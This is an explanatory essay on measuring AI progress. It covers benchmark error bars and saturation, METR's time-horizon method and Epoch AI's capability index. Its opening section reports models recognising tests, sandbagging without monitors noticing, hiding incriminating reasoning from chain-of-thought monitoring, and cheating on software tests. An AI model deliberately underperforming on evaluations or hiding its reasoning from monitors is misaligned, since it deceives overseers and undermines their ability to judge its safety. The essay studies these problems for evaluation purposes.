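A model may notice that a task looks artificial, or that its instructions resemble a known benchmark's. Researchers call this evaluation awareness. METR saw Sol reasoning about the evaluation environment, and OpenAI acknowledges in its safety documentation for GPT-6 Astra that evaluation awareness limits what its alignment tests can show. The successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of awareness, according to OpenAI's safety report as quoted by the newsletter thezvi.

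A model that recognises it is being tested could behave better than usual and so look safer than it is. It could also deliberately do badly on a test of dangerous abilities, which researchers call sandbagging, and so look weaker than it is. OpenAI found that when testers pushed GPT-6 Astra to evade its monitors, it could underperform on purpose without them noticing. This is evidence of what the model can do under pressure, but gives little indication of how often it would underperform without prompting.

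GPT-6.2 Astra's biology results show how hard it is to identify sandbagging from scores. The model did slightly worse than GPT-6 Astra on some of OpenAI's biology tests and slightly better on others. Of two outside testers, Sequitur Research found large improvements and SecureBio found both gains and losses. thezvi suspects that the model recognised some of the tests and held back. But OpenAI had also changed when the model refuses high-risk requests, which might lower its scores on biology questions, and the testers used different evaluations.

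Reading a model's chain of thought can help detect sandbagging, but this method may be becoming less reliable. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than Sol to include incriminating information in its reasoning, and that GPT-6.2 Astra is even better at avoiding detection in some tests.

METR found it somewhat reassuring that Sol's misbehaviour was so easy to see, because this suggested that OpenAI would also notice more serious problems. If a later model appeared to misbehave much less, METR might be more worried, since the model could have learned to hide its misbehaviour. METR therefore supports OpenAI's decision not to train models against the content of their chain of thought, because such training could teach them to hide their intentions. It also values monitoring of how models behave in OpenAI's own work, which had found incidents that OpenAI shared with METR. In METR's view,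 a traditional evaluation before release can't establish whether a model has improved or has only become better at evading the monitors, because telling the difference requires deep access to the developer's internal systems.

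## When a benchmark stops telling models apart

Luck affects a score even when no test questions have leaked and the model neither cheats nor holds back. A different set of equally hard questions would give a slightly different score, and so might a second attempt at the same set. This hardly matters when one model scores 30% and another 60%, but luck can decide which model comes first when the leading models are within a few points of each other.

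### Sampling error and paired comparison

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, treats a benchmark's questions as a random sample from a much larger pool of possible questions. A model's score is then an estimate of how it would do on the whole pool, and the standard error is the typical size of the error in that estimate. If a model answers a share s of n questions correctly,

standard error = √(s(1 − s)/n).

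If model A scores 92% and model B 88% on 400 questions, their standard errors are 1.4 and 1.6 percentage points. The standard error of the gap is the square root of the sum of their squares, or 2.1 points. A 95% confidence interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, so A's lead is 4 points, give or take 4.1, and the models could be equally good.

This calculation treats the two scores as if they came from different questions. But if the sample happens to contain many hard questions, both scores drop and the gap stays about the same. A paired comparison therefore uses the difference between the models on each question. Suppose A alone solves 28 questions, B alone solves 12, and the models get the same result on the other 360. A's lead is still 16 questions, or 4 points, but now

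standard error of the lead = √((0.10 − 0.04²)/400) ≈ 1.6 points,

where 0.10 is the share of questions on which the models differ and 0.04 is the lead. The lead is now 4 points, give or take 3.1, so luck is an unlikely explanation. Miller recommends that developers publish paired comparisons, since nobody can calculate them from a leaderboard that gives only total scores.

Related questions make a score less certain than the formula suggests. MGSM's 2,500 questions are 250 mathematics problems, each given in ten languages, and a model that gets a problem wrong in French will often get it wrong in German too. When Miller allowed for this in results from Anthropic's models, the standard error nearly doubled. On DROP, which asks many questions about each of 588 passages, it tripled.

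Many benchmarks have too few questions to reliably detect the score differences that people treat as meaningful. In one of Miller's examples, which assumes no randomness in the models' answers, a test needs about 1,000 questions to have an 80% chance of detecting a true 3-point difference. If the answers do vary from run to run, a test with 198 questions, the size of GPQA Diamond, has an 80% chance of detecting a difference only if it is about 13 points or more. Asking every question ten times reduces that minimum to 7.5 points.

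Adding questions to a benchmark does not remove errors caused by the test conditions. The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway* reports Epoch AI's finding that one model scored between 74% and 80% on GPQA Diamond depending on the settings. The open model GLM-4.6 scored about 80% through some hosting companies and below 40% through others, partly because some companies cut its answers short.

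### Ties at the top and ties at the bottom

*When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel et al., 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the best models score too close together to distinguish reliably and are also near the highest achievable score. If the models are tied well below that score, the benchmark has stagnated. MATH-500, a set of 500 competition problems, is saturated because the top five models in the study scored between 98.2% and 99.2%.

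When ARC-AGI-3 launched in March 2026, the leading models all scored near zero. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* gives the scores of four of them as 0.37%, 0.26%, 0.25% and zero, though ARC Prize later put the best launch score at 0.50%. Nobody could tell from these scores which company was closest to a breakthrough or how soon it would come. Alberto's *OpenAI GPT-5.6* gives later scores of 1.5% for Claude Opus 4.8 and 7.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.2% in July.

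Akhtar and colleagues measure how tightly the leaders are bunched with a saturation index. It compares the gap between the first and fifth models with the uncertainty in that gap:

R = (s₁ − s₅) / √([s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)]/m), and index = e^(−R²),

where s₁ and s₅ are the first and fifth scores and m is the effective number of items. An index of 1 means an exact tie, and an index near 0 means the models are well spread out. Akhtar and colleagues describe values from 0.7 as high and values below 0.3 as low.

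By default, the effective sample size, m, is the square root of the number of items. If the top model scores 92% on a 400-item benchmark and the fifth-ranked model scores 88%, m is 20, the uncertainty is 9.5 points, R is 0.42 and the index is 0.84, which is high. If m were the full 400, the uncertainty would be 2.1 points, R would be 1.89 and the index would be 0.03, which is low.

The square root is used because the benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand. Without it, the largest benchmarks would seem unsaturated even if the leading models were only a fraction of a point apart. This is a reasonable way to compare benchmarks across that range, but it discards most of the information in each one. An index of 0.84 therefore does not show that the first and fifth models are statistically indistinguishable. In this example they are borderline, and a paired comparison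 might separate them.

When Akhtar and colleagues used the full number of items instead of its square root, the ranking of the benchmarks changed little (a rank correlation of 0.92), but only 11 of the 60 benchmarks (18%) stayed in the same saturation category, out of five. The index is therefore more reliable for ranking benchmarks by saturation than for counting how many are saturated.

The index also can't distinguish saturation from stagnation, because it treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench, whose creators regularly replace its questions, has an index of 0.99 even though its top models score only about 79%. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation.

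### Which benchmarks saturate

Akhtar and colleagues calculated the index for 60 text benchmarks. They took these from developers' reports and highly cited papers, then searched for others to fill gaps. Twenty-nine had a high index, including 14 at 0.9 or above. "Nearly half are saturated" is only a rough summary, because the categories depend so much on the formula.

Older benchmarks were somewhat more saturated. The index was high for 43% of benchmarks less than two years old and 55% of those more than five years old, a difference that was not statistically significant on its own. When several properties were analyzed together, age and number of items had the most consistent relationships with saturation. Age may matter because developers have had longer to improve their models on older tests, although the data don't establish the cause. The relationship with the number of items is partly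 built into the formula, which gives a larger test a lower index for the same scores.

Benchmarks written or selected by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues give ARC-AGI as an example of one that had resisted saturation despite years of exposure. It has since become saturated too, so expert work may delay saturation but doesn't prevent it. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 scored 97.5% on the first version and 90.4% on the second, matching earlier records.

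Keeping test data private made no clear difference to saturation, and Akhtar and colleagues conclude that benchmark creators should not rely on it. However, only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, which is too few to rule out a large effect in either direction. If two of those four were saturated, for example, the 95% confidence interval for the saturation rate of private benchmarks would run from about 7% to 93%. Privacy also mainly guards against leaked answers, and a model can still reach the top of a private test by becoming good at the task.

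Age complicates other comparisons too. Multilingual benchmarks were less saturated than English-only ones, but they were 16 months younger on average. Benchmarks with known faults were more saturated, but they were about 21 months older, which also gave people more time to find the faults. Akhtar and colleagues found no meaningful difference in saturation between multiple-choice and free-response tests.

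### How long five benchmarks lasted

Tier 4 of FrontierMath, the research-level part, went from very hard to nearly solved within a year. The Decoder's *OpenAI's GPT-5.2 Pro solves math problems that stumped every AI model* reports a record of 31% in January 2026, up from 19%. In June, Claude Fable 5 scored 88% and GPT-5.5 about 75% on the corrected problems, according to The Decoder's *Claude Fable 5 outpaces GPT-5.5 by 13 points on FrontierMath's toughest problems*. 量子位's *AI数学的最后一道高墙，塌了！GPT-6 Astra刷穿FrontierMath Tier 4* (2026) reports that by 12 September, AI had solved every problem at least once and Epoch AI had declared the tier saturated. That count combines successes from different models and attempts, and GPT-6 Astra's own score was 97.6%.

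| Benchmark | Released | Earlier best score | Later best score | How long it lasted | Change of test set or conditions |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath Tier 4 | July 2025 | 31% (January 2026) | 97.6% (September 2026) | 14 months | 50 problems before June 2026, 43 after corrections |
| ARC-AGI-2 | March 2025 | 24% (2025 contest) | 90.4% (July 2026) | About 16 months | The first score is from a contest entry, the second from a general model |
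| ARC-AGI-3 | March 2026 | 0.37% (March 2026) | 62.7% or 99.9% (September 2026) | Under 6 months at the higher score | The lower score is from the Standard harness, the higher from the Provider Adapter |
| Humanity's Last Exam | 2025 | None on the same questions | 68% on HLE-Diamond (October 2026) | Under 2 years | 2,500 questions originally, a refined set of 1,000 in HLE-Diamond |
| SWE-bench Verified | 2024 | About 75% (August 2025) | 80.9% (February 2026) | About a year and a half | Same 500 items |

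"Lasted" means the time until a leading model came near the ceiling for the first three benchmarks, and the time until a major user dropped the test for the other two. Humanity's Last Exam had not saturated when Akhtar and colleagues examined it, since the first- and fifth-ranked models were 11.4 points apart. Artificial Analysis nevertheless replaced it with HLE-Diamond in October 2026. Models can still improve on the new test, particularly on knowledge questions, where Claude Opus 5.5 scores 58%, compared with 78% on reasoning questions.

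ARC-AGI-3 is also not saturated in the strict sense, because only one model scores near the ceiling, and with the Standard harness the scores of Astra, Opus 5 and Sol are far apart.

### Faulty items lower the ceiling

Wrong answer keys and faulty tests can put a benchmark's real ceiling well below 100%, as the audits of FrontierMath and SWE-bench Verified suggested. Observers may then mistake scores near that ceiling for stalled progress.

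Near the ceiling, faulty items also hide differences between models. Suppose 5% of the answer keys are wrong, and one model fails 2% of the sound items while another fails 4%. If both are marked wrong on every faulty item, they score 93.1% and 91.2%. The second model makes twice as many real mistakes, but its total failure rate is only about 28% higher (8.8% compared with 6.9%).

Correcting a benchmark's faulty problems can look like progress by the models. Epoch AI changed or removed 19 of the original 50 problems in Tier 4, which must account for some of the rise from 31% in January to 88% in June, but can't account for most of it. The January record was 15 problems out of 48. Even if those 48 had included all 19 faulty problems, and all 19 had been impossible to answer, the score on the other 29 would have been 52%. Better models probably explain most of the remaining rise, although the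 testing method also changed. Epoch AI ran the January test by hand on the ChatGPT website and the June tests with its standard software.

### Harder items, new items and retirement

A saturated test can be made harder, but scores stagnate if it becomes too hard. Epoch AI followed Tier 4 with unsolved Erdős problems, and four of the five models in the first trial solved none of them, so those four could not be ranked by their scores.

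Removing the easy problems, as Artificial Analysis did with CritPt v2, makes the gaps between models look bigger without adding much information. The standard error grows by almost the same factor as the gap, because the gap still comes from the same few problems. The shorter test is cheaper to run, and its results are easier to read. To compare the models more precisely, testers would need more problems that some models solve and others don't, or more attempts at each problem.

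New items of the same difficulty protect against memorised answers but not against saturation, as LiveBench illustrates. They also make old and new scores harder to compare. Artificial Analysis dealt with this when it revised AA-Omniscience, its test of knowledge and made-up answers. It removed questions that were too easy or already public, corrected ambiguous ones and added new ones, and then compared models' scores on the two versions. They were 2 points lower on average on the new one. A comparison like this lets readers judge how much of a later change is due to the revision. (Statistical scales can also join old and new tests.)

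Retiring a benchmark makes sense when neither kind of new item would help, or when its faults would take too much work to fix. Artificial Analysis dropped three tests from its index in October. Akhtar and colleagues recommend that benchmark creators decide at the start what would lead them to revise or retire a test. This would make it harder for a company to keep advertising its good score on a saturated test. A test that no longer separates the leading models can still be useful for evaluating small ones and for checking that a new version of a model hasn't lost an old ability.

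### When saturation is good news

A benchmark may also saturate because models have mastered what it tests, as with the grade-school math problems of GSM8K. Mint's *You were once smarter than AI at math. Yes, even you* reports that in 2021 OpenAI's system scored 55% on a test where children aged nine to twelve scored 60%, and that by 2023 the test was easy for the company's top model. Since the leading models' scores also held up on GSM1k, researchers don't need a harder version to know that these models can do grade-school arithmetic.

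This reading requires a valid test, scores close to the true ceiling and similar results on new items. It also depends on the model's intended use. A 2% failure rate may be fine for a homework helper but unacceptable for software that calculates drug doses.

ARC-AGI-3 is a less clear case. With the Provider Adapter harness at max effort, Astra used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of the levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to remain more efficient even after models could finish the games. Astra has mastered games of this kind, but they have fixed rules and definite goals, and ARC Prize does not regard the result as proof of general intelligence. ARC Prize is considering tests of open-ended innovation and self-improving AI.

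Results on a different set of games are a reason for some caution about earlier gains on ARC-AGI-3. Opus 5 scored nearly four times the previous record on ARC-AGI-3, but it was statistically tied with two other models on Witness, Guanghan Ning's private benchmark of puzzle games. It worked out the hidden rules of a familiar type of puzzle before making a move, but it did worse than the older Opus 4.8 when a game combined rules in a less familiar way. Ning thinks this is consistent with training on similar games, although his benchmark can't show what data Anthropic used.

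## Measuring ability by the length of tasks

Percentage scores lose their meaning when a benchmark saturates, and scores from different benchmarks aren't directly comparable. METR's time horizon avoids both problems in principle, because it measures tasks by how long they take a skilled person. Testers can add harder tasks without changing the unit, so models from 2019 and 2026 can be plotted on the same chart.

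In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) describes the horizon as the amount of human labour that a model can replace with a 50% success rate. People often misread a five-hour horizon to mean that the model can work alone for five hours, but the model usually finishes much sooner than a person would.

### How METR estimates a horizon

METR introduced the method in March 2025, in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025). It has five steps:

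1. Collect tasks of very different lengths. The original 170 came from three sets: SWAA (short steps in software work), HCAST (longer software tasks) and RE-Bench (machine learning research engineering). According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, training a simple classifier takes a person about 45 minutes, and training a robust image model takes about four hours.
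2. Time skilled people on the tasks. METR uses professionals in software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity. If several people succeed, it takes the geometric mean of their times, so times of one hour and four hours give two hours. Where nobody has succeeded, it estimates the time.
3. Run the model on every task repeatedly, around eight times each according to Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons*.
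4. Fit a curve that relates the model's success rate to the logarithm of the human time.
5. Read off the length at which the curve crosses 50%.

The curve is

P(success) = σ(β(log₂ h − log₂ t)),

where t is the human time for a task, h is the model's 50% horizon, and β is how steeply success falls each time the task length doubles. This is the formula from educational testing again, with log₂ h as the ability and log₂ t as the difficulty. But educational testers usually work out how hard an item is from the answers people give, whereas METR assumes that human time measures it.

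Suppose a model has a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7. Its expected success rates are:

| Human time | 15 minutes | 1 hour | 2 hours | 4 hours | 8 hours | 16 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Success rate | 94% | 80% | 67% | 50% | 33% | 20% |

The 80% horizon is where σ(x) = 0.8, which happens at x = ln 4, or about 1.39. Dividing by the slope gives 1.39/0.7 = 1.98 doublings, and 4 hours halved 1.98 times is about 1 hour.

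### The January 2026 revision

By the end of 2025 the best models were solving most of METR's tasks, including many of the long ones. In January 2026 METR released Time Horizon 1.1, which added 73 tasks, removed 15 and changed the description or human completion time of another 53, for a total of 228 tasks. The number of tasks that take a person eight hours or more rose from 14 to 31. METR also moved its tests to different software, Inspect, but found that this had only a small effect on the estimates.

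| Model | Original estimate | Estimate on the new tasks | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.5 minutes | 3.6 minutes | −57% |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 56 minutes | 60 minutes | +7% |
| GPT-5 | 138 minutes | 214 minutes | +55% |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 289 minutes | 320 minutes | +11% |

GPT-5's estimate rose by 55% even though the model was the same, mainly because METR changed the set of tasks and partly because of chance variation between runs. The new figure is still inside the original 95% confidence interval of 68 to 281 minutes, so it is consistent with the first estimate, but the size of the change shows that the exact number of minutes is not very reliable.

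The extra tasks made the estimates for the newest models more precise. The upper end of Opus 4.5's interval fell from 4.4 times its estimate to 2.3 times. But METR had measured human times for only 5 of the 31 long tasks and had estimated the rest. The long tasks matter most for the newest models, so errors in the estimated times would affect their horizons more than those of older models.

METR's suite soon ran short of long tasks again. *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026) gives Claude Opus 4.6, released in February, a horizon of about 12 hours, with a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours. Cotra, who works at METR, doesn't take the 12 hours literally. To calculate the interval, METR repeatedly draws a random selection from its own tasks, with some repeated and others missing, and estimates the horizon each time. When a selection contains few tasks that Opus 4.6 fails, almost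 nothing limits how high the estimate can go. Lee quotes METR's David Rein: "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it." In the next measurement, Claude Mythos Preview reached at least 16 hours, a length for which the suite has only five tasks.

### How fast the horizon doubles

The 2025 paper became famous for its finding that the best model's horizon had doubled about every seven months since 2019. METR's revision gives several other doubling times, depending on the tasks and the starting year.

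| Models released since | Original tasks | Time Horizon 1.1 | Yearly growth at the newer rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days | 196 days (with the original estimates for models before 2023) | 3.6-fold |
| 2023 | 165 days | 131 days | 7-fold |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days | 17-fold |

Changing the tasks shortened the doubling time since 2023 by about a fifth, because the estimates for old models fell while those for new ones rose. METR thinks the new tasks come from a slightly different range of difficulty because it had no rigid rule for selecting them.

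The trend's starting year matters more. Opus 4.5's horizon was 320 minutes in November 2025. One more year of growth at the rate since 2019 would take the best horizon to about 19 hours, while a year at the rate since 2024 would take it to about 93 hours. A trend that starts in a recent year shows a real acceleration sooner, but it is based on fewer models, so one lucky result can skew it.

The forum post *METR Time Horizons* argues that the acceleration is real but temporary. It puts recent growth at about tenfold a year and attributes it to reinforcement learning, which trains a model by rewarding successful attempts. Developers could increase their spending on reinforcement learning very quickly while it was a small part of their computing budgets. Once it is a large part, that spending can grow only as fast as the budgets do, so the post predicts slower progress in 2026 or 2027.

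Cotra's forecasts show how hard it was to choose between the trends. In January 2026 she expected the longest horizon at the end of the year to be about 24 hours, slightly above what the long-run trend implied. Opus 4.6 reached half of that within weeks, and in March she called her forecasts for software engineering much too conservative.

Part of the apparent acceleration may come from the scale. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, reanalysed results for 26 AI systems on the 228 tasks without assuming that each doubling of human time adds the same amount of difficulty. For AI systems, 30-minute tasks were barely more difficult than 2-minute tasks. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Raising the horizon from 3 to 30 minutes is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

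The leading models crossed most of the easy stretch between GPT-4 in 2023 and OpenAI's o1 at the end of 2024, which would have made progress in that period look faster than it was, but the easy stretch can't explain the later gains. Claude 3.7 Sonnet was already at 60 minutes in February 2025, and Opus 4.5 reached 320 minutes nine months later. Those two estimates imply a doubling time of about 113 days, still much shorter than seven months, although two noisy points are weak evidence for any particular rate.

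### Half the time or four times in five

A model that fails half its tasks is of limited use to someone who can't tell which ones it failed, so METR also publishes 80% horizons, which are much shorter. In the table below, the GPT-5 figures come from *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025), a forum post that relays METR's report, and the Opus 4.5 figures come from The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*. Both rows use METR's original tasks, and the other two use its newer ones. METR soon lowered its 50% estimate for Opus 4.6 from 14.5 hours to about 12.

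| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 4 minutes | 37 seconds | About 6 |
| GPT-5 | 2 hours 17 minutes | 25 minutes | 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 hours 49 minutes | 27 minutes | 10.7 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 14 hours 30 minutes | 1 hour 3 minutes | 13.8 |

(If a model had the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, the ratio would always be about 3.)

Between GPT-5 and Opus 4.5, the 50% horizon more than doubled, while the 80% horizon rose by two minutes. The slope in the formula fell from about 0.56 to 0.41, so task length predicted success less well for Opus 4.5. Opus 4.5 may really have been better at long tasks without being more reliable on short ones. But errors in the human times also flatten the curve. If METR labels a two-hour task as eight hours, a model that completes it will appear to have completed an eight-hour task.

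Over longer periods the two measures have grown at more similar rates, and METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* treats their trends as similar. From GPT-4 to Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon in the table grew about 220-fold, doubling every 4.5 months, and the 80% horizon grew about 100-fold, doubling every 5.2 months.

METR does not publish a 99% horizon, the figure many employers would care about. With a horizon of 4 hours and a slope of 0.7, the 99% horizon would be about two and a half minutes. Measuring it would take a very large number of short tasks with almost perfect scoring. If one task in 50 had a faulty test, even a model that never made a mistake would score only 98%.

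### Objections to the tasks, the people and the 50% bar

The writer Nathan Witkin and the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus are among the method's best-known critics. Between them, they object that the tasks don't represent real work, that METR timed too few people and chose them in a way that skews the results, and that a 50% success rate is too low a bar.

METR largely accepts the first objection as a limit on what the horizon means. Its 2025 paper says that the tasks capture skills used in research and software engineering, which is narrower than saying that a model can do any five-hour job. METR's study of SWE-bench patches also showed that horizons are shorter when maintainers judge the work than when tests score it. A similar gap appears at OpenAI. Its *Research acceleration* reports that agents succeeded on 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks in October 2026, well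 after benchmark horizons had passed ten hours.

The forum post *How to game the METR plot* extends the objection. In the original suite, only 14 tasks were in the range of lengths that determined the leading models' horizons. Most were cybersecurity contests and machine learning exercises, which AI companies train their models to do for commercial reasons. A company's model could therefore reach a longer horizon by solving one or two more of these tasks, even if the company didn't intend to game the chart and the model improved little at other work. The larger 2026 suite reduces the effect of any single task, but it still consists of the kinds of work that companies concentrate on.

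In response to the second objection, METR says that the choice of people affects the horizon much more than the trend. If everyone METR hired took twice as long as a typical engineer, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would be the same. METR acknowledges that the best engineers would be faster than its professionals. People who already know a codebase would also be faster, and Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, cites estimates that specialists might need only a tenth of the time. A five-hour horizon could then correspond to half an hour of a specialist's work.

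METR also excludes failed attempts when it calculates how long a task takes people, on the grounds that people often failed for reasons that had little to do with the task. This can make a task look shorter than it is. If one person finishes in two hours, another finishes in four, and a third gives up after eight, the geometric mean of the successful times is 2.8 hours, but the median for all three people is four.

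ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, tested how much such choices matter by carrying the uncertainty in the human times through the whole calculation:

- Doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis.
- Confidence intervals for the horizons became 14% wider.
- Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%.
- If METR's people were consistently faster or slower than others by about as much as individuals typically differ, horizons would move by a factor of 2.3. A horizon of 12 hours could then be anything from about 5 to 28.

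This is one person's analysis, and AI wrote practically all of its code, but the code is public for others to check. The analysis supports METR's answer with one important exception, which is that METR may have given harder tasks to better engineers. If so, the longest tasks would have taken the engineers who did the easy ones longer than the recorded times, and the true horizon would have grown faster than the chart suggests. ErnestScribbler could not test this and has asked METR for the data.

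The third objection is right about what a user needs, but it is a weaker criticism of the trend, because the 80% horizon has also grown exponentially. The 50% point is also statistically preferable because the curve is steepest there, so an error of a few percentage points in the success rate changes the estimated length least. The usefulness of a 50% success rate depends on how long the output takes to check. A programmer who can run a test in a minute loses little time when the model fails, but a firm that must redo an eight-hour analysis to find the mistake saves no time by using the model.

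### The November 2026 update

On 20 November 2026, METR published a larger revision, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), which covers public models and the abilities that matter for automating AI research and development. METR kept the time horizon but added a second measure, MCI, estimated with a separate statistical model.

The basic procedure is still to have models attempt tasks that people have also done, and to measure difficulty by how long the tasks take people. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which summarises an article in MIT Technology Review, says that METR added tasks estimated to take people much longer than those in the original suite, as well as more open-ended ones. Some abilities are still improving exponentially, but models remain weaker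 at tasks that require judgement than at coding.

Two of the new tasks test that judgement. In one, models designed new evaluations of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored them and found none useful. In the other, models graded philosophical arguments and did worse than people.

Both results fit a common explanation of recent progress. Reinforcement learning needs a quick and reliable way to tell whether an attempt succeeded, which coding and mathematics provide. Nobody can tell within minutes whether a new research direction was a good choice, so developers have much less to train models on. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor welcomed METR's move towards more creative tasks and was not surprised that models fall short on them. He thought a fuller understanding would take much more work.

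The evaluation-design task is close to what an AI research group needs, so its result is more informative than another coding score. But most proposals by people are probably not useful either, and the score of zero is hard to interpret without knowing how often the same staff would accept people's proposals. METR's study of software patches had such a baseline, and so does the philosophy task, although it is further from the work METR wants to predict.

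Measuring these abilities becomes harder in several ways as they improve. For example, timing people becomes very expensive. If METR wanted three people to attempt each of 30 tasks lasting 40 hours, it would need 3,600 hours of skilled work, or about two years of one person's time. At $150 an hour, that would cost $540,000, and some of the people would fail. METR can estimate the times instead, but then the human times that make the horizon easy to understand are partly guesses.

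Long tasks also give a model more opportunities to cheat, and cheating had already made METR's estimate for GPT-5.6 Sol unreliable. Open-ended tasks may have no automatic test for whether the work passes. People then have to judge it, which brings back the expense and disagreement that automatic tests were meant to avoid.

The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes another METR measure, the "expenditure horizon", which is the budget at which an AI system and a person would achieve the same improvement. The AI is cheaper below that budget and more expensive above it. The measure needs neither a pass mark nor a task length. METR tried it on the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible, and estimated that people spend about 16 hours, or $2,500, on each 1% gain in speed.

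Six models each started from an already fast version and could spend up to $10,000 per run. Claude Opus 4.8 found a real improvement of about 1.5% and GPT-5.5 one of about 1%, while the apparent gains by GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1 turned out to be noise. The estimated expenditure horizons ranged from zero to $3,300. Because the score is the size of the improvement, better models can keep scoring higher, at least until the contest has no more possible gains. METR considers the human cost very uncertain because it is based on interviews with two contributors and a model's estimates of the effort behind past improvements. An error in that cost would change every model's horizon.

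## Combining many benchmarks into one scale

METR has to keep adding tasks to its set and timing people on them. Researchers can also build a common scale with less work from existing benchmark scores, but different models have been tested on different benchmarks. Old models have no scores on most recent benchmarks, and few people run new models on benchmarks that older ones could already solve. A plain average of the available scores would favour models tested on easy benchmarks.

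### Estimating ability and difficulty together

Exam boards have the same problem when pupils take different exams, because a high mark could mean an able pupil or an easy exam. Stanford AIMS Lab's *AI Measurement Science* describes how psychologists developed item response theory to separate ability from test difficulty. The method estimates both at once from the results of people who answered some of the same questions.

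Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, applied the idea to AI models. Their method is the basis of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a capability index that Epoch AI updates as new scores appear. It treats each benchmark as a single item with a score between 0% and 100%:

expected score = σ(α(C − D)),

where C is the model's ability, D is the benchmark's difficulty and α is the benchmark's slope. Epoch AI compares this to chess, where players and puzzles can have ratings on the same scale. With an invented slope of 0.1, the formula gives:

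| Ability minus difficulty | −10 | 0 | 10 | 20 | 30 | 40 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected score | 27% | 50% | 73% | 88% | 95% | 98% |

The first 10 points of ability above the benchmark's difficulty raise the score by 23 percentage points, but the last 10 in the table raise it by only 3. A model whose score rises from 95% to 98% has therefore gained as much ability on this scale as one whose score rises from 50% to 73%.

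Three invented models and two invented tests, both with a slope of 0.1, illustrate how old and new benchmarks can be linked.

| Model | Old test | New test | Estimated ability |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 50% | Not taken | 100 |
| B | 88% | 27% | 120 |
| C | Not taken | 73% | 140 |

If the old test has a difficulty of 100, A's ability is 100 and B's is 120. B scored 27% on the new test, which puts that test's difficulty 10 points above B's ability, at 130. C's ability is 10 points above the new test's difficulty, at 140. C and A never took the same test, but C's ability is 40 points higher than A's, and the formula predicts that C would score 98% on the old test.

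This comparison depends entirely on B. If B had seen some leaked answers and scored 95% on the old test, its estimated ability would be 130, the new test's estimated difficulty would be 140, and C's estimated ability would be 150, which is 10 points higher because of a leak in B's training data. When many models have taken both tests, one inaccurate score distorts the estimates less. Enough models must also take both tests to estimate the slopes, which this example treats as known.

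The starting value of 100 is arbitrary. Starting from 0 would give abilities of 0, 20 and 40 and the same predictions, because the formula uses only differences. Doubling all the abilities and difficulties and halving the slopes would also leave the predictions unchanged, so someone has to choose a zero and a unit. Ho and colleagues gave WinoGrande, an old test of common sense, a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1. The published index instead sets Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. Because the zero is arbitrary, these scores don't mean that GPT-5 is 15% more able.

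### How Epoch AI calculates the index

Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores from 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of the possible model-benchmark pairs. They fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes by minimizing the squared differences between predicted and actual scores, with a small penalty for extreme values. The fit did not use release dates or computing budgets, so the rise in ability over time is not built into the method.

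The current version, described in Epoch AI's *Methodology*, produces a range of plausible values for each model and reports the average with a 90% credible interval. It allows some benchmarks to be noisier than others. A model needs at least four scores between 10% and 90% to be included, because scores near 0% or 100% reveal little about ability.

Benchmarks also differ in slope, which is how quickly scores rise with ability. WeirdML, a set of unusual machine learning problems, and ARC-AGI have the same estimated difficulty of 145.4, but a model's ability must rise by about 35 points to go from 20% to 80% on WeirdML and by only 13 on ARC-AGI. The forum post *A benchmark is a sensor* attributes such differences to a trade-off. A benchmark whose questions are all about equally hard detects small differences between models, but only in a narrow range of ability. Questions of varied difficulty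 cover a wider range, but there are fewer at each level, so the results are noisier.

Epoch AI's *Overview* counts 41 benchmarks in the index, and its *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that seven more were added in July 2026. Epoch AI estimates everything jointly, so new data can slightly change a model's value even if nobody has retested it. The scale is least certain for the hardest new benchmarks. Ho and colleagues think they probably overestimated the difficulty of these benchmarks, because few models had done well on them.

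The index predicts benchmark scores fairly well. For benchmarks with more than 40 results, the average R² was 0.81, where 1 means perfect prediction, although the index was fitted to those same results. Comparing it with METR's time horizons is a more independent check. Ho and colleagues fitted a line relating ability to the logarithm of the horizon on about 60% of the models and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, compared with a median of 0.62 for the 18 individual benchmarks that had enough data.

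### Whether equal steps mean equal progress

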